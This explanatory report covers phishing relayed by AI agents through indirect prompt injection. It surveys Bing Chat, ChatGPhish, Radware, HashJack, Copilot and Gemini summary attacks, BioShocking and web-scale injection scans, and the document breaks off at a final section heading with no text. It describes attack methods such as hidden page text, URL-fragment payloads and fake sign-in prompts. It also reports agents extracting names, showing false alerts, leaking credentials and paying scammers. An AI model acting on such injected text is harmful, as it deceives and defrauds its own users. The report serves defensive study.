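# Phishing relayed by AI agents: when a web page gets an agent to ask its user for passwords, payments or approvals

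## How a web page can ask a person for something through their agent

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a bank, an employer or a familiar company to get a password or a payment from a person who would refuse a stranger. AI agents have opened a new route for it. An agent is an AI system that reads outside content and acts for a user through tools such as a browser. Hostile text on a web page can lead an agent that reads it to make a request of its own user. The user hears only from the agent, even though a stranger wrote the text that prompted the request. A relayed request is one that originates in untrusted content and reaches the user as a message or prompt from the agent.

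Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text and continues it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as a model that plans, a perception component that turns files and web pages into something the model can process, tools that carry out actions, and a memory that holds what came before. These parts work in a loop. The model picks a step, such as opening a page. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result, here the page's text, to the end of everything the model has received so far. The model then processes the whole sequence again and picks the next step.

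The weakness is that the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the words of an unknown web author all end up in one sequence. A database can receive commands separately from data, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains, but a language model receives both in the same input. Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from a page, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. This training can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions on a page, so it may still follow them. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content an AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of the user. It is called indirect because the attacker never has to interact with the system, which reads the text while carrying out the user's request.

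### Bing Chat turned on its user

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that a model retrieves, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Early research on hostile prompts had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into categories from conventional computer security: theft of information, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated answers and loss of service. They argued that connecting a model to retrieved content blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted page is close to running untrusted code.

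Two of their demonstrations relayed requests through Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, which could read the page open in the Edge browser if the user allowed it. In one, text planted in the page gave the assistant the goal of learning the user's real name, but didn't suggest any topic or technique. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers who visit a particular site. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, made small talk about plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their own. Later it used the name to urge them to open a link. If a user didn't give their name at first, the assistant could ask again later in the conversation.

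In the second demonstration, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their shopping account to claim it. It also said the offer would expire soon, which added pressure the researchers had not specified.

For any of this to happen, the user only had to chat with Bing about anything while the prepared site was open, as Greshake explains on the web page that accompanied the work. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but similar text could still steer it when it came from a page. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, a note on his programming blog, called letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

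These sessions show that a web page can ask a person for something through their agent, but not how often this happens. Greshake and colleagues ran the Bing Chat attacks on local files and played the victims themselves. They reported no success rates because they considered measurement in open-ended conversation a hard problem. They also conceded that the assistant's persuasion was sometimes blatant. Later demonstrations, including ChatGPhish and BioShocking, involve newer commercial assistants.

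### A request in four stages

An invented example shows how a user can miss the usual warning signs of phishing. Nora wants to attend a seed swap at her local library and asks her agent to find the date and add it to her calendar. The agent finds the event on a gardening forum, where a stranger has left a comment intended for agents.

First, the agent reads the forum page. Nora trusts the agent to look things up, and so far she has good reason to. She hasn't chosen to trust the forum, and may never learn that the agent went there. Because she doesn't see the page's web address, she can't check whether it looks odd, as phishing courses teach people to do.

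Next, the comment misleads the agent into treating a new sign-in to Nora's calendar account as part of the job. The comment gains some of the standing of Nora's request because the agent reads both in the same sequence, not because it has judged the commenter reliable. The agent's next message will not mention the comment's author, who may have an unfamiliar username and have joined the forum only yesterday.

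The agent then tells Nora that her calendar session has expired and asks for her password so that it can finish. Nora trusts the agent, which is acting on the stranger's text, so in effect she is trusting the stranger. The request doesn't look unsolicited, because she opened the conversation, set the task and is waiting for an answer. It also sounds normal, since sessions do expire and agents have legitimate reasons to send people back to a login.

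Finally, Nora answers, trusting the agent with a password as well as a library date. The password is now in the conversation, and a misled agent can pass it on if it has a tool that reaches the web. Her only remaining clue was that the agent asked for a password now, when it could open her calendar this morning without one. To catch that, she would have to stop in the middle of an errand and reason about how her software works. Li and colleagues describe the change in mindset as a move from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

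If the agent had instead sent her to a copy of the sign-in page, she would have seen an address, and a careful user might have noticed that it was wrong. This safeguard is limited because chat assistants can display a link as ordinary words instead of its address, as Greshake and colleagues pointed out.

Li and colleagues call the wider pattern agent-mediated deception, meaning that someone deceives a person through a compromised agent that the person trusts. They say it differs from phishing because the user, having delegated a task, is not on guard against a stranger, and because the attacker first manipulates the agent and then uses it to manipulate the person. Their description of this as a new paradigm seems a little strong, since a fraudster who takes over a colleague's mailbox also writes from the right address to people who expect to hear from that colleague. An agent adds a request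 that arrives in the middle of a task, fits the task, and comes with answers to follow-up questions. When the researcher in the Bing Chat session asked what the link was, the assistant immediately produced a tailored explanation. Li and colleagues ran an experiment with 303 participants to test how many people see through this kind of deception.

Their term also covers attacks in which the agent asks the user for nothing. In one of their examples, a hidden note in a résumé steers a recruitment agent towards a particular candidate, and the agent gives the manager bad advice.

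### Secrets, payments and approvals

A relayed request can seek a secret, a payment or an approval, and these do different kinds of damage.

A secret is anything whose value depends on others not having it, such as a password or a one-time login code. For the journalist in the Bing Chat demonstration, the secret was a name. Once an attacker has a secret, they can use it elsewhere, even long after the conversation with the agent has ended.

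A fraudulent payment request may cause the whole loss in a single transfer, and it need not look new. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection on a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own. The user already meant to pay that supplier, so only the account number has changed, and it comes from an assistant the user has no particular reason to doubt.

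Approving a request can be dangerous even if the user types no password and sends no money, because the agent may already have access to a mailbox or a saved card. Often the only safeguard against misuse of that access is a rule that the user must confirm. A relayed request for approval reaches her through the agent's oversight channel, which consists of the messages, questions and approval prompts she uses to supervise it. If the agent writes its own description of the action it proposes, she has to judge that action using information from the component the attacker has misled. Even if she reads carefully, she can be deceived because the description may be false, and the record will still show that she agreed.

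Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority. An OWASP guide applies the term to agents. A relayed approval involves two deputies, the agent and the person it asks. The guide also lists attacks that wear down human reviewers by giving them more decisions than they can properly examine.

Relayed phishing is easy to confuse with silent theft, in which a misled agent hands over secrets without asking anyone. Greshake and colleagues describe a scenario in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, collects personal data and sends it off. The agent never consults the user, so she isn't deceived, and the remedies limit what the agent can reach and where it can send things. An attacker needs the user when the agent doesn't hold what the attacker wants, or when a rule blocks the action until she consents.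 Better protection against silent theft could well push attackers towards relayed requests.

Relayed phishing also differs from phishing that criminals write with AI. A language model can remove the spelling mistakes that used to give such emails away, but the email still arrives uninvited from outside, with a sender and an address that a person or a mail filter can check. A relayed request comes through the victim's own assistant, and in 2023 Greshake and colleagues suspected that people might believe a search engine's output more readily than an email.

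### OWASP's "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation"

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical security risks for agents, developed with more than 100 contributors. The ninth risk is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". In the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario summarize it as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. They present all ten risks as ones early adopters have already experienced, and they name a case for six of them, but not for this one.

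OWASP updated its threat guide at the same time to match the list, and the guide covers the subject at more length under the heading "Human Manipulation". OWASP reasons that users who trust an agent are less sceptical, which makes the agent a good tool for social engineering. One of the guide's two scenarios is the invoice fraud. In the other, a compromised assistant tells its user to click a link to a supposed security update, but the link leads to a phishing site and the user loses an account.

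Little of this is specifically about web content. OWASP attributes the invoice fraud to indirect prompt injection but doesn't say whether the planted text was on a web page, in an email or in the invoice itself. It also doesn't say how the attacker compromised the assistant in the second scenario. Hidden prompts that take over an agent fall under a different entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", which is first on the list. Nora's seed swap would fall under both the first entry, because a comment misled her agent, and the ninth, because she wrongly trusted the agent's message.

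The ninth entry also covers cases with no attacker. The security company Aikido describes it as covering misaligned agents as well as hostile people. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, the developer Velida writes about his own health-data assistant and worries mainly that he will believe a trend it has made up. He also quotes OWASP's guidelines for the entry. One calls for human approval before risky actions, and another calls for a plain-language summary of the risk, "not model-generated rationales".

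## Demonstrations on commercial assistants

Between July 2025 and September 2026, security researchers published cases in which Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity's Comet relayed a stranger's request to the user. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so their forecasts of harm warrant some skepticism. Their basic results are harder to doubt because, in several cases, the assistant's vendor reproduced them.

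### ChatGPhish: a false alert under a real summary

The security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, the case most like Nora's seed swap, on 29 May 2026. A researcher opened a software project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and chose a menu option in the Firefox browser that has ChatGPT summarize the page. The project's description contained text meant for ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced a normal summary of the project, followed by a notice, with a link to click, that someone had added a new device in Pristina to the user's account.

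The notice came from whoever wrote the project's description, and ChatGPT hadn't checked any account. Permiso repeated the test on its own page about Kosovo to rule out a quirk of GitHub, and the reply again ended with a deceptive link. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, since the browser only passes the page's text to ChatGPT.

The fault lies partly with the model, which followed instructions on a page it was supposed to summarize, and partly with how the ChatGPT website displays replies. ChatGPT writes links and images in Markdown, a simple notation that the website turns into working links and visible pictures. The website did the same for links and images from the summarized page, without showing where they came from. They appeared in the same style as the rest of the reply, the first half of which was true.

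A provenance label, which shows the user where a statement came from, would probably have made the warning unconvincing. A warning about a new device looks official when it seems to come from ChatGPT, but it would look absurd if labeled as coming from a stranger's coding project, which can't detect sign-ins to the user's account.

The automatic links mattered because they put the user one click from the attacker's site. The user could still hover over the link to see the address, and a password manager would not normally recognize the wrong site. In a second version, Permiso bypassed these protections by making a QR code appear in the reply. The user scans the code with a phone, which opens an address that the computer never displayed as text, so the computer's protections have nothing to check.

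Images in the reply also exposed information about users who clicked nothing. Whenever ChatGPT's website displayed the reply, it loaded the images from the attacker's server, and each request revealed the user's IP address, the type of browser and the time. Permiso says this is enough to confirm that a particular target read a particular page through ChatGPT, which would help someone planning a more personal attack.

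Permiso's demonstration stops at the link and the QR code. Permiso describes no false sign-in page behind them, so the user was asked only to click or scan. Stealing a password is a plausible next step, but the demonstration did not include it. Permiso also does not report how many attempts it made, so the alert may have appeared every time or only occasionally. Its claim that other browser assistants run the same risk if they display links and images in this way is reasonable, but it tested only ChatGPT, accessed through Firefox.

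Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that runs vulnerability reporting programmes for software makers. The next day OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given, and the report was marked "Not Reproducible". On 1 May Permiso sent a new version with fuller instructions and screenshots. It also dropped a claim in the first report's title that the flaw allowed cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code inside someone else's website). The second report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report. This implies either that the earlier report had also been dismissed or that the first assessment of Permiso's second report was mistaken. On 7 May Permiso asked to discuss the phishing risk further, and its timeline shows no reply before publication.

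Permiso mentions no fix. Two days after publication, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* said OpenAI apparently hadn't made one, but it based this on Permiso's timeline and did not report a new test. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT in late May 2026 and no evidence about later versions.

### A checkout page made to order

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, published in September 2026, gets much closer to an actual theft. The researchers, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, injected text through documents and emails and did not test web pages. In one setup, the victim uploads a shared file that someone else has edited. In the other, the assistant has access to the victim's mailbox and reads an email from the attacker while doing something the victim requested.

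In the main example, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied that the answer was ready and gave a link. Clicking it downloaded a file, which opened in the browser as an Amazon-style shopping page with a form for an email address, password, shipping address and credit card details. When the researcher playing the victim filled in the form, the page sent everything to a server that Radware controlled.

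The assistant built this page itself. The attacker chose in advance which details the form should collect but left the theme open, and the assistant took the theme from the user's request. Radware says that someone who asked for help with banking could have received a banking page instead. The lure therefore adapts to the person, whereas an ordinary phishing email about headphones mostly reaches people who aren't shopping for them, so the fraudster has to send a great many. Unlike attacks that only steal what is in the assistant's memory, this one can also collect things the assistant never had, such as a card number.

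Radware also tried that simpler kind of theft in a second version, where the page contained no form. Opening the page was enough to send out what the assistant already knew about the user, including a home address and the times when the user usually went to a café and came home.

The shopping version works only if the victim clicks a link, opens a downloaded file and types a card number into it. The browser shows the file's location on the user's own computer where Amazon's address should be, which gives a careful shopper a clue that Nora lacked. Radware did not test whether shoppers notice it.

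Microsoft received the report on 16 January 2026 and said it had passed the findings to the product team. OpenAI received it on 31 January, and on 4 February Bugcrowd told Radware the report was "Not Applicable". When Radware later repeated the attacks, they no longer worked on Copilot or ChatGPT. The researchers take this as a sign that both companies had blocked the specific methods they used. That is likely, but neither company told them so, and a routine model change can also break an attack that depends on how a model responds to certain words.

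### HashJack and the bank's own website

In ChatGPhish, the attacker had to put text on a page. In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025), who works for the network security vendor Cato Networks, showed that an attacker can use a legitimate website without changing it. He put the text after the # sign in a link, which browsers normally use to jump to a place on the page. Browsers don't send this part of the link to the website, so the site's owner never receives the text and can't filter it. The AI browsers he tested did pass it to their assistants. The attacker still has to get someone to open the link and then ask the assistant a question.

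Two of his six scenarios are relayed requests. In both, a user on a mock bank site asked the assistant about new services and benefits. In the first, the answer included a security warning, the phone number of a fake support line and a link to a WhatsApp chat. In the second, it included a link for logging in again, which led to a site the attacker controlled. In a real attack, the user would be looking at the bank's genuine page the whole time, which would be close to ideal for a fraudster.

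Both requests appeared in full in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Microsoft's Copilot for Edge also showed them, but displayed a confirmation dialog when the user clicked a link. Google's Gemini for Chrome displayed the text and often turned the links into Google searches, so a click didn't lead straight to the attacker. Even with these measures, a worried customer can still dial a phone number in the message. The same prompts failed on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and on OpenAI's browser, Atlas. This is only weak evidence in favour of both, since Simonovich reports no attempt to adapt the prompts to them.

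Three of the other four scenarios involved bad information, such as a false drug dose. In the last one, Comet sent the user's account details to the attacker in the background, but the other two products did not.

The three vendors gave three different answers:

- Microsoft received the report on 20 August 2025, confirmed the problem in September and reported a fix on 27 October. It said it had also dealt with similar variants.
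- Perplexity's reporting programme, again run through Bugcrowd, closed the case on 19 August as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. Simonovich sent more scenarios and the case reopened, then sat for seven weeks. In October Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report and rated the problem critical. The final fix came on 18 November.
- Google reproduced the behaviour within two days and gave it a low severity. Its Chrome team did not count it as a vulnerability, and its abuse team marked a second report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The problem remained when Cato published on 25 November.

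In *WebPromptTrap* (Waizel and Aviv, 2026), Cato's researchers tried to obtain a user's approval through BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. They hid the hostile text in a blog post, where a human reader could not see it. When a developer asked for a summary of the post, the summary recommended following a link to a page for authorizing access to a GitHub account, which looked like any other authorization page. If the developer approved, the attacker received a token that gives access to the account without a password. Cato told the BrowserOS team in November 2025, and version 0.32.0 contains a fix.

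Waizel and Aviv suggest that a browser could show summaries without clickable links, or with links only to the site the user is already on. Either rule would also have made ChatGPhish less convenient for the attacker.

### Email summaries came first

The trick of putting a false warning below a true summary predates ChatGPhish. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described it in July 2025 for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI products. When a user asked Google's Gemini for Workspace to summarise an email, the summary ended with a warning that the user's Gmail password was compromised and a number to call. Invisible text in the email produced this warning. The email needed no links or attachments, the things mail filters look for.

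0DIN rated the attack's social impact as moderate because attackers can send it in bulk but still need a user to act. Figueroa recommended that Google visually separate the assistant's text from quoted source material and let users find out why a given line appeared in a summary. Google had already published measures against similar attacks, but this one still worked. When asked for comment, Google said it had deployed strong defences and was training its models against such attacks, Kovacs reported in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*.

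Permiso's earlier *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026) compared three places where an office worker can have Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarize an email. The summary button in the Outlook mail program sometimes refused to process a suspicious message, sometimes summarized it normally, and occasionally let through bits of the injected text. Outlook's chat panel was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal summary. In the full demonstration, the added text was a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link.

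A short test email with obvious instructions led to a refusal, but longer and more natural emails sometimes got a different result. Few users would guess any of this, because they see all three as Copilot. Someone who gets a refusal in one window may well try another.

Permiso also saw Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link, so that a click would have sent internal conversations outside the company. This may partly explain Microsoft's response. Microsoft received the report on 23 January 2026, reproduced the behaviour within five days and finished rolling out its patch on 11 March. It also gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI did not do for ChatGPhish. In July, Microsoft (2026) added a filter to its email security product for large customers that detects text aimed at AI assistants. The filter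 quarantines the clearest cases, but it only checks incoming mail, so it can't protect someone who asks for a summary of a web page.

### BioShocking: theft without a question

In June 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack in which a page gave AI browsers a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. LayerX reasoned that an agent that believes its situation is fictional may act as if its actions had no real consequences. All six agents tested, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, copied login credentials from the user's GitHub account, instead of asking the user for them, and sent them to the attacker. The credentials were in a harmless test file. According to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), none of the six flagged this as a violation of its rules.

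This theft involved no request to the user. LayerX wants browsers to ask for confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. That would help against this attack, but it would also give the user one more question to answer when the agent may already be following an attacker's instructions.

The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that LayerX told the vendors about the problem between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, the three smaller browsers in the test, did not respond.

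### Product flaw or ordinary deception

OpenAI accepted a report about an agent that steals credentials but rejected Radware's report about an assistant that helps a stranger ask for them. OpenAI told the Radware researchers through Bugcrowd that they had not shown how the attack differed from other cases where someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file.

This argument has some merit. Fraudsters use email and phone calls to persuade people to open malicious files, and nobody reports this as a defect in the phone. A browser that displays a phishing site is working as designed. If every successful deception counted as a flaw in the product that delivered the message, a reporting programme would be overwhelmed with cases its engineers could do nothing about.

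Babo and Nakibly replied that the victim in their attack starts the conversation, waits for the answer and gets the link from a system they already trust, and that the assistant can use the victim's current task to make the lure more convincing. They received no further response. Their reply explains why people might fall for the attack, but OpenAI could accept all of this and still say that the weak point is human.

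HashJack is a better argument against OpenAI's position. Five products handled the same kind of text differently. Two did not relay it, one put a dialog in front of the links, one turned many of the links into searches, and Comet showed them. If a product's design determines whether a stranger's request reaches the user, and in what form, the design is at least partly responsible. The maker of an assistant decides what its software does with text from a page and how it displays the result, whereas a phone company can't tell a fraudulent call from an ordinary one by listening in.

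OpenAI's reasoning is most persuasive for Radware's shopping page, where the victim has to download and open a file, although even there ChatGPT wrote the file. It fits ChatGPhish poorly, because a false account alert already appears in ChatGPT's reply before the user has any decision to make, and nothing shows that a stranger wrote it.

Google's position is harder to assess because Simonovich records the verdict and the severity ratings without any explanation from Google. "Intended Behavior" may mean only that Gemini is supposed to take the page's full address into account, since Google can hardly intend it to recommend false support lines.

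Microsoft patched its Copilot flaw quickly but described it as a data leak rather than as deception. Its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the severity as "Important". Tenable's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), the security company's database entry for the same flaw, gives a score of 7.1 out of 10. The score assumes a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity (whether data and output are what they should be). Both entries largely leave out the false security alert, which is the main subject of Permiso's report.

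The scoring system contributes to this by lowering the score of an attack that needs a user to do something. This is sensible, because such an attack fails whenever the user doesn't cooperate. 0DIN rated the Gemini case moderate for a similar reason. But a relayed request is designed to get that cooperation. Researchers who want a quick fix would probably benefit from showing that some data leaks as well.

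Still, the companies' responses follow no simple rule. Perplexity first saw no security impact in HashJack and then rated it critical, and it closed the BioShocking report although that attack stole credentials outright. OpenAI marked one ChatGPhish report as impossible to reproduce and the next as a duplicate. Some of this variation probably depends on who read each report and how much detail it contained, so a "Not Applicable" from a reporting programme is weak evidence that a problem is harmless.

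### What one success can establish

A single success is enough to show that an attack is possible, and these attacks succeeded on products with very large numbers of users. After the Bing Chat sessions of 2023, it was still somewhat unclear whether such attacks would work once makers had more experience of them, because the assistant was new. These attacks show that three years later, commercial assistants that had been through several rounds of defences could still relay a stranger's request.

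None of the reports includes the number of failed attempts. Researchers tend to publish screenshots of successful attacks, and Permiso's work on Copilot suggests that success can depend heavily on the choice of window or the length of an email. Estimating a success rate takes many attempts under fixed conditions, which these researchers did not set out to make. The results also go out of date. Radware's attacks had stopped working by the time it published them, and WebPromptTrap concerns versions of BrowserOS that a careful user would have replaced.

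These demonstrations don't show how often criminals use such attacks. Google told Kovacs in July 2025 that it had seen no evidence of the Gemini method in real attacks. That statement covers only one method in one product at one time, and Google had an interest in being reassuring. Searches of live websites for injected text provide more direct evidence.

The demonstrations also do not show how many people would comply. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw for Permiso, told Underhill for *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026) that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. He may well be right, but he had planted the alert and knew it was false. A user who didn't know that might click at once, or might wonder why a summary of a coding project mentions their account.

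## Injected requests found on live websites

Security teams have found thousands of live web pages with text written to steer AI systems. Very little of that text tells an agent to ask its user for something, and no team reports that anyone lost money or a password that way. Either attackers rarely try relayed requests, or the searches are bad at finding them.

### Two scans of the public web

The two largest searches both used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected text. They reviewed the matches because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan,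 which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Most of this text has little to do with fraud. Website operators wrote about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections themselves, many of them to annoy or turn away bots that copy their pages. The largest group consists of instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Others forbid AI training on a page or are meant to make a bot reveal that it is one. Only 13 injections were meant to extract confidential data, such as access keys, and their target was the AI system. None of the researchers' categories covers asking a user for a password or a payment. Only 220 of the Common Crawl injections were in comments or other posts by visitors, like the post that misled Nora's agent.

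To test whether such text works, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. In six cases a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent with tools would act on such text.

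Google described a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Its Gemini model sorted the matches before people reviewed them. Google found pranks, self-promotion and messages meant to keep agents away, along with a small number of attempts at data theft and some at destruction, which looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the number of added pages is unknown. Google mentioned that a page could have an assistant send its user to another site but did not report finding such a page.

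### Pages that push agents to pay

Some live pages are plainly fraudulent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence key as the way to fix a programming error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency transfer. Its operators had packed the page with search terms so that agents working on coding problems would find it.

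Zscaler doesn't explain how it found this site, but it traced nine more through the same GitHub account. These also asked for small payments, for things like market analyses and copyright disputes, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit and told it to operate independently. Four of the 26 models paid, two of them Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong a claim for a sandbox with no real money at stake. The agent could also pay without asking anyone, and most people would presumably want it to ask first.

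Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that users should require human approval for every financial transaction. This is sensible, but it would turn the attack into a relayed request, with the misled agent asking its user to approve $3 for a licence. The sum is trivial and the reason fits the task. A user who opens the site to check will see the same bill.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a broader catalogue in March 2026. It drew on data the company's systems collect and described twelve cases and a scam advertisement. In three of the cases, the text is meant to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send someone $5,000 without involving its user. Others are meant to make an agent delete data, reveal company contacts or repeat a word millions of times.

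The advertisement, for "military" glasses, contains 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system.

Of the attempts Unit 42 found, 28.6% sought irrelevant output and 6.2% sought unauthorized transactions. Unit 42 does not give the number of pages behind these percentages. It rates severity by what the writer of the injected text apparently wanted, because it has little information on which attempts succeed.

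*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found by checking its own telemetry for a few common phrases. The injections on these sites include another donation scheme and an attempt to obtain a secret access key.

### Three requests to a user

Zscaler, Unit 42 and Sewani describe 34 cases in total, or 32 without duplicates. Zscaler and Unit 42 both list the running-shoe site, and Unit 42 and Sewani both list the $5,000 transfer. Three of the 32 cases would make the agent pass a request or an invitation to its user. Four others would bias what the agent tells people but wouldn't ask them for anything.

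| Report | Cases | Request to the user | Slanted advice | Agent acts alone, refuses or produces junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Unit 42 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Sewani | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| All three, without duplicates | 32 | 3 | 4 | 25 |

Only one of the three requests involves a payment or a login. In Unit 42's third case, a script contains instructions for the agent to send its user to a subscription page for a paid plan and to start a Google login. Unit 42 classes this as an attempted unauthorized transaction. But the plan seems to belong to the service the site advertises, and Unit 42 doesn't report that the login page was fake, so this may be aggressive marketing rather than phishing.

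The other two come from Sewani's list and are milder. One is an instruction for AI systems to send people to the website that contains it. Sewani calls this traffic hijacking, but the site's owner may just want people to visit instead of reading a summary. The second is a request to credit the author, with a suggestion that readers contact him about consulting.

Khodayari and colleagues found many more injections of the first kind, which tell an AI system to send its user to a named site. They counted 1,262, all on 359 pages of a single website, so the total reflects one owner's decision. This is quite possibly the website Sewani found, since the wording matches.

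Slanted advice could do more harm than any of these requests. The eleventh site in Zscaler's report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text gave invented trust ratings and told AI systems to present the imitation as the official site, even to people looking for the login page or asking whether DeBank was safe. If this worked, a user who asked an agent where to log in would get the fake site's address. The site could then ask for the password itself, so the agent wouldn't have to. Zscaler doesn't report what the site did with its visitors.

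The imitation DeBank site fooled none of the 26 models when Zscaler also supplied the real site. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when the other sources didn't include the real site, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that checks a second, genuine source would probably be harder to fool.

Unit 42 found a similar attempt to promote a phishing site that impersonated a betting platform. In its two other cases of slanted advice, the injected text praises a job candidate and a spa.

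### The search for victims

None of these reports identifies a user who gave a password, payment or approval at a misled agent's request, or confirms that an agent complied outside a test. Zscaler came closest to checking, because anyone can look up the payments a cryptocurrency wallet has received, whereas card payments leave no public record. The scam's wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier scams.

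OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support this claim, which comes from a summary written by an AI system.

*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), from the security company Darktrace, puts the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful as of May. That estimate covers prompt injection in general, so it doesn't show whether any of those victims answered a request relayed by an agent.

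Criminals are interested in indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for it. In October 2026, Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign whose emails included text aimed at email agents. Neither finding shows that a user complied.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because a successful relayed request would leave few distinctive traces. If Nora had approved a payment, her bank would have seen her paying from her usual device. After the theft of her password, the calendar company would have seen someone log in with the correct one. The gardening forum's server log would record that an agent had fetched a page, but not what the agent then told Nora. Her conversation with the agent might connect these events, but neither the bank nor the forum can read it.

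Nora might report a stolen password without mentioning the forum, since she never saw it. By the time anyone investigated, the comment might be gone. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

Small payments make the scam even harder to detect. Banker suspects the scammers chose amounts of $1 to $5 partly to avoid fraud alerts and suspicion. Someone who pays $3 for a useless licence key may never realise it was a scam, and may not bother to report it if they do.

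### Vendors and blind spots

Like most of the companies behind the staged demonstrations, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against such attacks. They advertise it in their reports, which may affect how they describe their findings. Unit 42 rates a hidden comment about deleting a database as critical, whereas Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed. On one of Sewani's sites, a label in the page's code calls the hidden text "AI funnies". He treats the label as cover for an attack, but the text could just as easily be a joke. Khodayari and colleagues, an academic team with no product to promote in their paper, see mainly a conflict between website owners and the bots that collect their content.

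The scans also miss a great deal. A site can show malicious text to agents and a harmless page to everyone else, in which case Common Crawl may store only the harmless version. The archive also leaves out most social media, where Google says people have observed prompt injections. The phrase lists can miss text that is in other languages, inside images or worded in unfamiliar ways. The scans would also miss text carried in a link, as in HashJack.

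Phrase lists are especially poor at finding relayed requests. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 99% contain an explicit instruction to abandon the task, but the figure is high partly because they searched for phrases of that kind. A forum comment that makes a new calendar login sound like part of the task may contain none of those phrases, so a scan could miss it even if the page were in the archive.

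## Controlled attack tests on agents

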